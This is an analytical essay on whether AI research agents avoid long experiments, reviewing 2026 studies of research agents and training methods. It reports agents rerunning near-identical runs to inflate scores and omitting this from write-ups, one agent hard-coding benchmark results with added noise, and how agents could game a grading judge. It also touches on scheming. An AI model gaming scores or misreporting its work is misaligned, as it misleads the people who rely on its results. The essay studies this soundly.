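Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas paper is about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The TabPFN paper is about building a detector for when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use, separate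 credit for renting GPUs, and web access, and it could check its remaining time and money at any point.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the Personas paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents repaired broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments without help, so engineering was not the problem. The reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

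The agents then quickly gave up those hypotheses. In the Personas project, the agent planned to compare three methods and set aside about 42 hours for exploration. When a quick test of the first method gave some positive results, it ignored the other two and ended exploration after five hours. When one early test found no effect, it also dropped its intended main claim, that a trained trait would carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained. In the TabPFN project, the agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no detector of this kind could work and wrote a paper about the failure.

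After seeing agents commit too early in pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues tried to prevent it with an exploration gate. This rule stopped the agent from writing the paper in the first 48 hours unless a subagent (a separate copy called in for one job) judged that it had explored enough. The rule didn't help. It controlled when the agent could start writing, but an agent can settle on a conclusion long before that.

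To check whether OpenClaw was the cause, the researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. They added a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left.

| Run | Exploration | Model-use credit spent | End of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, Opus 4.8 | Ended after 5 of 42 planned hours | Just over a third | Used an extra day for one nine-hour test, which failed |
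| TabPFN, Opus 4.8 | Rejected six approaches in 14 hours | About 40% | Submitted with two hours left |
| TabPFN, GPT-5.6 Sol | Went through hypotheses for most of the run | All of it | Ran out of credit with nearly 100 hours left |

### What a small test can rule out

Dropping an idea after a small test is sensible only if the test would have found the effect. Suppose an agent gives an idea a 30% chance of being right. It runs a small test that detects a real effect 30% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right falls only to

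(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.24.

A negative result from a larger test that detects a real effect 90% of the time would have cut the probability that the idea is right to 4%. After the small test, the idea is still almost as promising as before, so an agent with days of unused time should usually run the larger test. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents instead rejected their hypotheses using small datasets, many of them synthetic or assembled by hand.

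Some of those rejections were still correct. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper and had co-written the original, wrote from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. Nguyen objected to the conclusion that, because a few signals had failed, none could succeed. So the agent's mistake in this project was to stop looking for new ideas, and it may not have rejected any good ones.

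### Why the exploration ended early

Neither agent in the two Opus runs used up its GPU credit, which rules out the simplest innocent explanation, a shortage of compute. The other three (limited ability, the scaffold, and habits from pretraining text) are harder to rule out.

The unspent money is weak evidence of impatience, because the $3,000 paid for the model's own reading and writing. An agent that starts a three-day training run and waits for it spends almost nothing, so a very patient agent could also finish with most of its credit left.

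How the agents spent their time is more informative. They used nearly all of their six days, but spent much of that time revising. The TabPFN agent put its draft through ten rounds of AI review, each of which ended in a "weak reject", and responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. A subagent's review comes back much sooner than the results of a new research direction, so a short-horizon preference would produce roughly this behavior. But the researchers had told the agents to get AI reviews, so the instructions could also have produced it.

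The Personas agent also did things that a short-horizon preference would not predict. It extended its negative finding to models of up to 14 billion parameters, which took about seven GPU-hours per random seed. When the researchers extended the deadline by a day, it spent nine of the extra hours on a single test of a new method on three GPUs. It used long experiments mainly to confirm a conclusion or as a last resort, which is more consistent with trusting its first results too much than with avoiding slow feedback.

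Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents misjudge time because they learned from human text. An agent can edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but the schedules it has read about are for people, who can't work that fast. This is a version of the explanation from pretraining habits. If it is right, agents should overestimate how long their own work takes and finish early. GPT-5.5's behavior on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents improve small language models, fits this prediction. According to a note on the leaderboard, a person had to prompt it to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out.

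The GPT-5.6 Sol run best fits the short-horizon hypothesis, even though the agent spent all of its credit. It went through one hypothesis after another and began to scale up a candidate only when most of the credit was gone. Long experiments would have used little credit and filled some of the 100 hours it left unused. But bad planning also explains this, because an agent has no reason to save credit if it doesn't realise that the credit will run out before the time does.

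The coauthors disagree about the cause, and of the explanations they propose, myopia is the closest to a short-horizon preference. The logs aren't enough to identify the cause, because an agent would also abandon ideas early and then polish what was left if it lacked creativity, couldn't let go of an early conclusion or had functional fixedness (seeing only the usual way to use something).

The study is also limited to two research questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. That matters for the scores, but less for the finding that the agents stopped exploring early, which is visible in the logs. Reading logs takes judgement, though, and ten of the twelve coauthors surveyed before the runs expected the agents to take shortcuts. A fault in OpenClaw also forced the scaffold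 to restart the agent's session five times for Personas and 14 times for TabPFN. The agent lost some of its memory with each restart, which may have made it more likely to forget instructions such as the planned exploration time.

Nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days, which would have been the most useful comparison. The original work took much longer and used far more GPU time. A person with a six-day deadline might also run small tests, choose a direction on the first evening and spend the rest of the week writing.

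### Three thousand GPU-hours

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported InnovationEval, a test with a much larger compute budget and a result that a program could score (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It measures whether an agent can find an improvement to machine learning as good as one that people found recently. In this first version, the improvement to match is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of training a language model in which the model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

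Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, 75 times the budget of a TasteVal attempt, to develop a new training method that beat a strong existing one. The agents had no internet access, and SDPO was too recent for them to have learned about it in training. Fable's method gave no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%.

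When the agents got stuck, they reran almost identical training runs and kept the best result. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and the transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable mentioned them only in passing.

The size of the effect depends on how much the scores vary by chance. If identical runs have normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the best of n runs beats the average run by about

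0.56σ for n = 2, 1.54σ for n = 10 and 1.87σ for n = 20.

The first ten runs therefore add a lot of false progress, and the next ten add only 0.33σ. Repeating runs is a dependable way to raise the score on a noisy task without any new idea.

Compute-driven choice doesn't explain the reruns either, because an agent short of compute wouldn't use it on runs that it expects to teach it nothing. A preference for speed doesn't fit well, since a rerun takes as long as the original. A drift towards fast programs, as in the Kaggle experiment, doesn't fit well either, because the method that Sol submitted made training slower. The reruns look more like the behaviour of an agent that is trying to raise its score and has run out of better ways to do it. In TasteVal, where the scores have little noise, a later version of Fable rarely repeated a run even to check whether a result was real. Both behaviours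 make sense for an agent that repeats experiments only when repetition raises its score, but they involve different models and tasks, so a common cause is only a guess.

InnovationEval also put stronger models through something close to the hint test from the fixed-budget benchmarks. By the time Epoch finished, newer models had come out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these three models matched the original result.

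Fable 5.1's decision to abandon SDPO is a rare case in which outsiders know that an agent was wrong to give up. That mistake doesn't show a short-horizon preference, because another attempt at SDPO might not have taken longer than whatever the agent tried instead. The experiments probably failed because of mistakes in the implementation, and bad results from faulty code look the same as bad results from a bad idea. This and the failure of an agent that had the full paper suggest limited ability. Owen and Bye likewise conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as having them.

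The 15% figure compares the agents with SDPO, a human project that Epoch chose because it worked. The comparison leaves out human teams that spent similar amounts of compute on post-training ideas that failed. A fairer baseline would be the results of several human teams given the same starting code and 3,000 GPU-hours each. The 15% result shows that the agents fell well short of a good paper, but it doesn't show that they did worse than a typical research project.

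### Time and hardware in 117 papers

A larger but less demanding study shows more clearly how agents divide their time. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three agents to choose a research idea in a given field of computer science, run the experiments and write the paper. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields. None of the 117 resulting papers was good enough for a leading conference.

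| Agent | Average time per paper | Planned experiments | Underpowered papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 13.0 hours | 10.6 | 26% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 6.8 hours | 5.7 | 41% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 4.1 hours | 13.2 | 82% |

Zhang and colleagues call a paper underpowered if its evidence is too narrow for its claims, for example because it uses one small dataset where several are usual. Slower agents wrote fewer such papers. With only three agents, this order could easily be a coincidence, but Kimi Code's place in it has a plausible explanation. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on them, and in 77% of its papers the text didn't match the code or the results. In one case it had hard-coded the benchmark results and added random variation to them.

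Made-up results are weak evidence of a short-horizon preference. Making up a result is faster than running any experiment, but an agent could also do it to avoid a ten-minute run that it can't get to work. The agents' plans are better evidence, because an agent makes them before anything has gone wrong. Codex planned the fewest experiments and often described its papers as pilot or feasibility studies from the outset. One of them tested a single image model on a single small dataset. Limited ability to run long experiments doesn't fully explain this, since Codex rarely reported anything it hadn't done. Caution in choosing projects would explain it better, and so would a learned preference for projects that are sure to finish.

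The instructions probably contributed. Zhang and colleagues gave all the agents short guidelines, which told them to estimate the running time of their plan and, if it was over budget, to use fewer seeds, smaller models and fewer datasets. The experiments in the guidelines' example take half an hour each. The guidelines also recommended using the same fixed random seed for every method, and an agent could easily take that as permission to use only one. Yet using a single seed was one of the reasons Zhang and colleagues counted a paper as underpowered. The guidelines can't explain the differences between the agents, which all had the same ones, but they may have raised the rate for all three.

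Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better hardware would help. They reran Codex on the eight fields that need GPUs, three times each, replacing one older A6000 GPU with eight H100s and keeping the same budget as in the first runs. The average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. They conclude that the bottleneck is the agent's ability to design experiments, not compute.

The result is evidence against a shortage of compute as the only explanation. If Codex had been running small experiments only because it had a small GPU, eight much faster ones should have led to larger experiments and better scores. But the test measured scores, not the length of experiments, so an agent that used the extra GPUs for longer runs and wrote them up badly could have received the same average. The overall fall of about a quarter of a point may be noise, because the changes by field range from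 a gain of 0.22 to a loss of 1.00 and each field had only three papers per hardware setup. Much more hardware brought no visible benefit, which we would expect from either a lasting preference for small experiments or a lack of ability.

They also found that the AI reviewers gave credit for honestly reporting negative results, which human reviewers would not have counted as a strength. The agents in the shadow evaluations responded to criticism by making their papers more modest and more candid about their failures. If developers train agents using such reviewers as judges, a small, honest negative result could become a dependable way to earn reward, and a quick one, because an agent can reach it without finding an idea that works.

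*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares agents with people on a larger scale, using 152 outstanding papers from ICLR, another leading conference. It gives the agents a context comparable to the one the human researchers had and measures how closely the agents' decisions match the human ones at each stage. In 456 attempts, the agents often failed to arrive at the key decisions. This shows that their research choices differ from people's, but not whether they favor shorter experiments. Testing that would require comparing how long the agents' proposed experiments would take with how long the published ones took.

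### When people choose the metric

Agents that do useful research outside such tests mostly work under conditions that someone else has set. The best-known case is Karpathy's autoresearch, the five-minute tuning loop. The agent kept only about 3% of its roughly 700 changes, and each one it kept cut training time by a little over half a percent on average. These small, quick, scoreable improvements might look like a perfect example of a short-horizon preference, but the agent did not choose the five-minute loop.

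But Karpathy made the choices that would reveal a preference. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the agent edits one fixed file of training code to improve one validation score. Karpathy also set the length of the loop. An agent that strongly preferred month-long experiments would have produced the same kind of record, because it could not start such experiments. The record shows only what the agent chose to change next within a five-minute run.

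Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, described in August 2026, are a more ambitious example of the same arrangement. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that looked for training methods to reduce unwanted behaviour in small language models. The agents worked on ten kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours or until their scores stopped improving. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU and got a score on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see and build on each other's results.

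The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the ten behaviours, Chen and colleagues had ideas from experienced human researchers, and the agents' best method did better in all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' best score was the highest of about 150. The highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well a method works, for the same reason that reruns helped in InnovationEval. The results on the hidden benchmark and the larger models are better evidence.

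These results weaken the assumption that short experiments produce shallow findings. Thirty minutes of training on a small model was enough to find methods that worked at a larger scale. Where that is true, an agent loses little by preferring half-hour runs. But short runs would miss ideas whose benefit shows only late in training, like the redesigned component in the example of a week of compute. The gains also depended on the choice of benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise only one, the methods didn't generalise.

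Chen and colleagues, not the agents, set the half-hour limit on training runs, and the agents' rate of work suggests that longer runs might have been better. Five agents that produce about 150 scored methods in 48 hours spend about an hour and a half on each, a third of it on training and the rest on reading, writing, code checks and scoring. Two-hour runs would have roughly halved the number of methods, to about 77, but given each one four times the training. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on how many promising methods need more than 30 minutes of training to show their value. If Chen and colleagues had let the agents choose the length of each run, the experiment could have shown whether they ever chose longer ones.

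The variety of ideas the agents chose stayed roughly constant over a run, with a slight decline, while their scores kept rising. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, by contrast, RL on research ideas made a model's proposals much more alike. The agents at Anthropic were not learning by RL while they worked, so the difference fits the view that training, rather than pursuit of a score, caused the narrowing in Si and colleagues' experiment. But the systems differ in too many other ways for this to be more than suggestive.

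Chen and colleagues also tried accepting a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. This raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, respectively. The agents could propose much more unusual methods than they normally did, and sometimes these worked better. The hypothesis requires a similar gap between what agents can do and what they usually do, but in patience rather than originality.

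Chen and colleagues chose this field partly because it already had public benchmarks. They contrast it with alignment problems that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. Every agent in the study worked on a checkable task because people had decided that such tasks were best to automate first. As agents take on more research of this kind, the overall mix of research will shift towards checkable work even if the agents have no preference for it. Company data on what research agents are doing can't distinguish the agents' preferences from people's choices unless it also includes who chose each task.

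### Three days on one proof

The clearest evidence in 2026 that agents can persist comes from mathematics. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open question about quantum computers. The theorem implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary one. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the company's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson (2026), one of the conjecture's two namesakes, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

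This result is hard to reconcile with a strong short-horizon preference that affects every kind of long project, because an agent that gave up on anything without an early payoff would not still have been working on the problem on the third day. The agents in the shadow evaluations, however, had six days and abandoned their main ideas on the first day.

An agent that spends three days searching for a proof could still prefer quick feedback. The search consists of many small steps, and the agent can examine each one as soon as it has written it down. If it writes them in Lean, a program can check them too. The feedback delay at each step may be only minutes, much as Karpathy's agent worked for two days without ever waiting longer than one short run. A three-day training run, by contrast, gives the agent nothing to learn from until the run has made some progress, and perhaps nothing until it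 ends. The hypothesis is about willingness to wait days for feedback, which working on a project for days doesn't demonstrate.

The scaffold may have supplied some of the persistence as well. A system built for research on hard problems can try many approaches at once or restart a model that stops, as the loop in the TabPFN project did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Reports of proofs also include little about failed runs, so they can't show how often agents give up.

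A preference for checkable results would produce this pattern of succeeding in mathematics but giving up early on open-ended research. In both settings the agent can tell that it hasn't finished. In the shadow evaluations, it learned this from reviews and could respond by weakening its claims until the paper was at least honest. In mathematics, admitting a gap in a proof doesn't complete it, so the agent can finish only by continuing to work. The difference could equally come from ability, because mathematics depends much less on judging which noisy experiment to trust.

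There is some evidence that the agents don't produce only the quickest kinds of mathematical result. Counterexamples are often the easiest results to verify, because one object and one calculation can refute a conjecture, so an agent that preferred quick checks might be expected to produce many of them. The forum post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) looked at the 300 most-discussed open problems and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. This is a rough guide to what agents prefer, because people chose many of the problems the agents worked on and a conjecture may allow only one kind of answer. But the AI results also include long proofs, which an agent that accepted only quick results would not have found.

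## Ways to counteract a short-horizon preference

Nobody has shown that research agents have a short-horizon preference, so a developer who tries to counteract one may be fixing a problem that doesn't exist. It makes sense to start with remedies that take few resources or would improve an agent's research anyway.

### Longer and more varied episodes

The most direct remedy is to vary the time limit across training episodes, state it in the prompt, and make some episodes long enough for slow experiments to be worthwhile. An agent then earns more reward if it plans around the time it has, as in the earlier example of sweeps and long runs.

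Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a trial of longer episodes in *KLong*. They trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce research papers, a task that can take more than 12 hours. They considered that too long for RL, so they cut attempts off after two hours in the first stage of training, four in the second and six in the third. A judge model scored the code written by then, so an unfinished attempt could still earn reward. On PaperBench, a benchmark of paper replication, the model scored 55.9 before RL and 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 after the three stages. Each stage continued from the one before, so extra training may explain the gains as well as the longer limits do.

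Liu and colleagues got a larger effect with fewer resources by training the model, before RL, to imitate thousands of long attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average running time of the model's own attempts rose from 1.5 hours to 8.9, and its score rose from 38.6 to 55.9. Models can evidently learn from examples to keep working, and a developer has to generate each example only once. However, a model trained this way also copies its teacher's habits, including any preference for short experiments.

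Training on short episodes alone may not prepare agents for longer tasks. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned by imitation to complete every four-action workflow, but it completed only 25% of eight-action workflows and no sixteen-action ones. Models could learn the longer workflows when trained on them directly. These results concern ability rather than preference, and the model was very small.

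Training on attempts that are too long can also do harm. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that learned command-line work from attempts of different lengths. Those trained on the shortest attempts gave up too easily, and those trained on the longest kept working when they should have stopped. An agent in the second group would write a working script, notice a small formatting flaw and break the script while fixing it. On one task it succeeded in three of eight tries and took about 23 rounds of commands per try, while an agent trained on attempts half as long succeeded in five of eight and took 13. Eight tries are too few to establish the difference in success, but research agents could plausibly develop the same problem. An agent trained only on problems that reward persistence might keep a hopeless three-day run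 going, so its training would still need to include short-budget tasks.

The main objection is the amount of compute required. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic number of episodes. It describes Faraday, a research agent that the company Inherent trained by RL, using about 659 updates with 80 attempts each, or roughly 53,000 attempts. Each attempt lasted at most an hour and used a seventh of a GPU. The table shows how much GPU time the same number of attempts would take if each used a whole GPU for the full episode.

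| Episode length | GPU-hours | Calendar time, one batch after another | Calendar time, six batches overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 53,000 | 27 days | 5 days |
| 8 hours | 422,000 | 7 months | 5 weeks |
| 3 days | 3.8 million | 5.4 years | 11 months |

The last column assumes that the model producing an attempt can be up to six updates out of date, the most that Falck and colleagues allowed. A rich developer can buy 3.8 million GPU-hours but can't make a three-day experiment finish sooner, and the model being trained would probably be obsolete in 11 months.

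A developer could instead make only some episodes long. If one episode in twenty lasts three days and the rest last an hour, the average is 4.6 hours, and the long episodes use 79% of the compute. The developer would also need to stop the short episodes from dominating the updates, as quick programs did in the Kaggle experiment. Liu and colleagues had a related problem even though all their attempts had the same time limit. The attempts ended at the same moment, the judge couldn't keep up, and the machines running the agents sat idle until the researchers let the next round start early.

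Another way to save time is to run the long experiments in advance. The training environment could store the results, return one as soon as the agent asks for it, and deduct the time the experiment took, such as three days, from the agent's stated time budget. The agent would face the real trade-off between one long run and many short ones without anyone having to wait. But it could only choose among experiments that someone had already thought of, so it would learn when to choose a long experiment but not how to come up with one.

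### Faraday and rewards from a judge

A rubric reward removes the need for a score that a program can compute. Faraday is the most complete attempt so far to train a research agent this way.

Falck and colleagues built Replica, a set of 310 tasks drawn from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has to reproduce that figure by running the experiment behind it. It has an hour, a seventh of an H200 GPU and internet access. Most of the original experiments don't fit into that budget, so the agent is told to run the most faithful smaller version. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers and the 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

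Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter open model, Qwen3.6-27B, that can delegate work to OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Faraday decides what to run and interprets the results, and Codex writes most of the code.

For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric from the paper without seeing the missing figure. After an attempt, a judge based on GPT-5.5 gets ten minutes in the agent's workspace, where it can read the code, rerun it and compare the result with the original figure. It gives a score between 0 and 1 on each of five criteria:

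- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its compute
- whether it acted honestly

The reward is the average of the five. To reduce noise, Falck and colleagues averaged three separate judgements of each attempt in the later stages of training.

They also had the judge divide the credit among the agent's turns. Ordinary GRPO treats every token of an attempt alike, so a lucky attempt reinforces its bad decisions as strongly as its good ones. Here the judge gives each turn k a weight uₖ, and the training program multiplies the update for every token in that turn by the weight. It first rescales the weights so that

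Σ uₖ nₖ = Σ nₖ,

where nₖ is the number of tokens in turn k. The total size of the update therefore stays about the same, and only its distribution over the attempt changes. Suppose an attempt has a planning turn of 1,000 tokens and a reporting turn of 3,000, and the judge thinks the plan mattered three times as much per token. After rescaling, the plan gets a weight of 2 and the report a weight of 0.67.

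When Falck and colleagues switched off the weights that divide credit within an attempt late in training, the reward collapsed after about 50 updates. With the weights on, most of the credit went to the early and middle turns, and turns that delegated work to Codex got more than others. Decisions about which experiment to run mostly fall in those turns, so weighting credit this way could shape them more precisely than a single score does. It can't fully correct them, though. If an agent writes that quick experiments are always best and then does well, a small weight makes the update reinforce that sentence less but doesn't discourage it.

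Before RL, the Qwen model was the weakest of the agents tested on Replica, even with help from Codex. After RL, Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the held-out ones. On the held-out tasks, its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Running 24 rounds of automatic prompt search for GPT-5.5 barely narrowed the gap.

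Faraday had trained against the same judge that produced these scores, and the rival models had not. Falck and colleagues therefore asked human experts to rank attempts without knowing which agent had made them. The experts put Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 rankings. But the researchers had picked cases where the judge had scored Faraday clearly ahead, so the rankings don't show that people prefer its work on average.

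### What Faraday learned about time

Faraday's better scores came mostly from more thorough experiments. For one task's figure, which shows how a model's accuracy grows with the amount of training data, Faraday repeated the training five times at each data size and reported the spread, while the best GPT-5.5 attempt trained once per size. In another task, Codex gave up on training a small network and tried to set its weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to make the training work. Agents in TasteVal and in the 117 generated papers often skipped repeated training runs, so a judge that reads the code can apparently teach an agent to use compute to make a result reliable.

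That is a better use of an hour, but it doesn't show that Faraday would choose a longer experiment if it had a week. All its training experiments had to fit within 30 minutes at first, and later within an hour. Falck and colleagues chose short tasks partly to get through more of them and partly because they consider running quick experiments with minimal versions of an idea a valuable skill that transfers. The skill is valuable, but the short-horizon hypothesis predicts that agents will overuse it. An agent that has practiced shrinking experiments over 53,000 attempts might keep shrinking them when it no longer has to.

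In a small test, Falck and colleagues asked Faraday and Claude Opus 4.8 to reproduce eight figures at full scale, and gave them the resources each figure needed, up to eight hours and eight GPUs. Faraday had the higher average score and won on five of the eight. If the agents were equally good, Faraday would win at least five 36% of the time. Each agent also had only one attempt per task, and nobody had checked the judge against people at this scale. The test still makes it less likely that training on one-hour tasks ruins an agent for eight-hour ones. It can't reveal a preference for short experiments, because the agents were reproducing experiments that had already been chosen. A more informative test would give Faraday a question and eight hours, and record how long its experiments were.

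Under this hypothesis, a rubric reward mainly counteracts the preference for checkable results, because it can reward work that a program cannot score, such as reading transcripts or a careful negative result. The preference for speed depends on episode length, which a rubric does not change.

### How an agent could game the judge

If training goes on long enough, the agent learns the judge's errors. Falck and colleagues measured how well their judge agrees with people on ten tasks where it and a simpler judge disagreed most. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other. It was 0.19 between their judge and human experts, 0.30 between two humans, and 0.66 between two runs of the judge. If there are no ties, the judge orders a pair of attempts the way a human does about 60% of the time, and two runs of the judge order a pair the same way about 83%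 of the time. Averaging three judgements makes the reward steadier but doesn't correct a bias, relative to people, that all three share. The tasks were chosen to be hard, so agreement is probably better on ordinary ones.

Faraday's training makes cheating harder by hiding the rubric from the agent, letting the judge rerun the agent's code, and including honesty as a grading criterion. As another precaution, Liu and colleagues trained KLong against a different judge model from the one PaperBench uses. Both judges ranked three test models in the same order, but the training judge scored each one 1 to 8 points higher.

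The criterion for compute use is the one most likely to go wrong. A developer who wants patient agents would naturally reward them for using their whole budget, but an agent can earn that reward by running a weak idea for longer. A padded three-day run looks the same from the outside as a necessary one. To tell them apart, the judge would have to work out what the agent could have learned from a shorter run, which requires the same judgement that the developer is trying to train.

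### Predicting value before the long run

An agent has less reason to avoid slow ideas if it can predict which ones are worth the compute. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) built a predictor for this purpose at Meta, described in *AI Research Preference Models*. They note that an agent can propose far more experiments than it can run, so its choice of which to run matters a lot.

The predictor extends AIRA-dojo, an agent that writes a program, scores it, modifies the best program so far and repeats. It normally writes and runs one modification at a time. With the predictor, it writes 15, a language model compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. The simpler version of the predictor reads the plans, the code and the scores of earlier programs. The other version first spends up to five minutes on small pilot experiments with the candidates.

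Foster and colleagues tested both versions on 20 machine-learning tasks from AIRS-Bench, with ten attempts per task and 24 hours on one H200 GPU per attempt. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the worst score any agent got and 1 is the best published result.

| Way of choosing among 15 candidates | Average score after 24 hours | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random (the ordinary agent) | 0.684 | 24 |
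| Predictor that only reads | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Predictor with pilots | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best on validation data | 0.748 | not comparable |

The last row is an upper bound, because Foster and colleagues didn't count the 14 discarded runs against the agent. The reading predictor closes 42% of the gap between random choice and that bound, and the predictor with pilots closes 70%. The gains are barely statistically significant. A random run with either predictor beats a random run without one about 59% of the time, and both confidence intervals start just above 50%.

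The version of the predictor that only reads added about 40 minutes of model time to a 24-hour attempt. Saving nine of those 24 hours through better prediction gives an agent time for a slow idea, but doesn't make it choose one. AIRA-dojo used the saved time for more modifications of its best program, as it was built to do.

The main objection is that a predictor may itself prefer ideas that show their value early. Foster and colleagues tested how often the predictor picked the better program in 1,000 pairs from earlier attempts. It was right 78.5% of the time with five minutes for pilots, 82.8% with 30 minutes, and 84.0% with four hours. Longer pilots hardly helped, which suggests that most of the ideas in this set show their value quickly, but ideas that take longer to check may not.

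The pairs also came from searches that kept building on whatever scored well at first. Foster and colleagues counted a program as better if it or any of its descendants reached the higher score, because they wanted to reward ideas that could be improved. They acknowledge that this favours early high scorers, which the search had developed further. The search rarely developed programs that started badly, so their potential was rarely tested.

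A knockout tournament amplifies such a bias. Suppose one of the 15 candidates is a slow idea that would beat all the others after three days but looks mediocre in a five-minute pilot, so it wins each comparison only 30% of the time. It has to win four rounds, so its chance of being run is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, compared with 6.7% under random choice. The predictor is therefore about eight times less likely than random choice to select this idea, even if it is right about nearly everything else.

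The predictor was least accurate when the pilot left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) or the schedule that lowers the learning rate during training. Both usually help late in a run, so they are tempting to drop from a five-minute pilot, but a pilot without them is a poor guide to the full experiment.

### Steering agents that are already trained

People who use an agent can change its working conditions, though not its training. Jaffe and Sherburn tried one such change on TasteVal. An agent can ordinarily sit idle while an experiment runs, but in their variant Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking until the experiment finished or the model had written 200,000 tokens.

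On six of the eight tasks, the forced thinking made the model 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the same model without it, but the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so there may be no real gain. The total cost rose by 53%, so forced thinking is a poor choice when money is the limit and makes more sense when GPU time is. The thinking costs about the same whether the experiment takes one GPU-hour or a thousand, so the extra expense would matter less in a project with long runs.

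The changes in the model's behaviour are more interesting than the multiplier. Besides writing down predictions, the model read more widely and listed in advance what would make it stop an experiment. An agent that has written "stop if the loss is above 3.2 after ten hours" is less likely to stop a run after one hour because it looks slow. The list could just as easily contain rules that stop runs too early, so a person would have to check it. Unlike with the exploration gate that failed in the shadow evaluations, they could do this before the compute is used.

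A blunter method is to give the agent less control over how compute is used. The person running a project could reserve, say, a third of the compute for experiments that last at least a day, and the agent could propose which ones to run. No published study appears to have tested this.

An agent that reserves compute gives up the gains it could have made by using that compute for tuning, as in the example of a week of compute. It therefore makes sense to reserve compute when the gains from quick experiments have started to level off, rather than at the start.

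The objection is that a quota forces the agent to run long experiments without making it better at choosing them. The agents that Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours spent some of them on nearly identical reruns, and an agent with a quota to fill could do the same. Someone would have to approve each use of the reserved share, and that person would need the research taste the agent lacks.

A reserved share has a second use that might justify it anyway. The agent could spend part of it on ideas picked at random from those that it or a predictor rejected, and run them to the end. This would show how often the rejections were wrong, and over many projects a developer could learn whether its agents are missing good slow ideas. The results would also be better data for a predictor than the record of a greedy search, because the slow starters would have been run long enough to succeed.

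### Longer horizons and safety

Some people who worry about advanced AI would prefer agents to stay short-sighted. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, which examines whether an AI might behave well during training in order to gain power later. Such an AI would need a goal that concerns what happens after training. Carlsmith calls this a beyond-episode goal.

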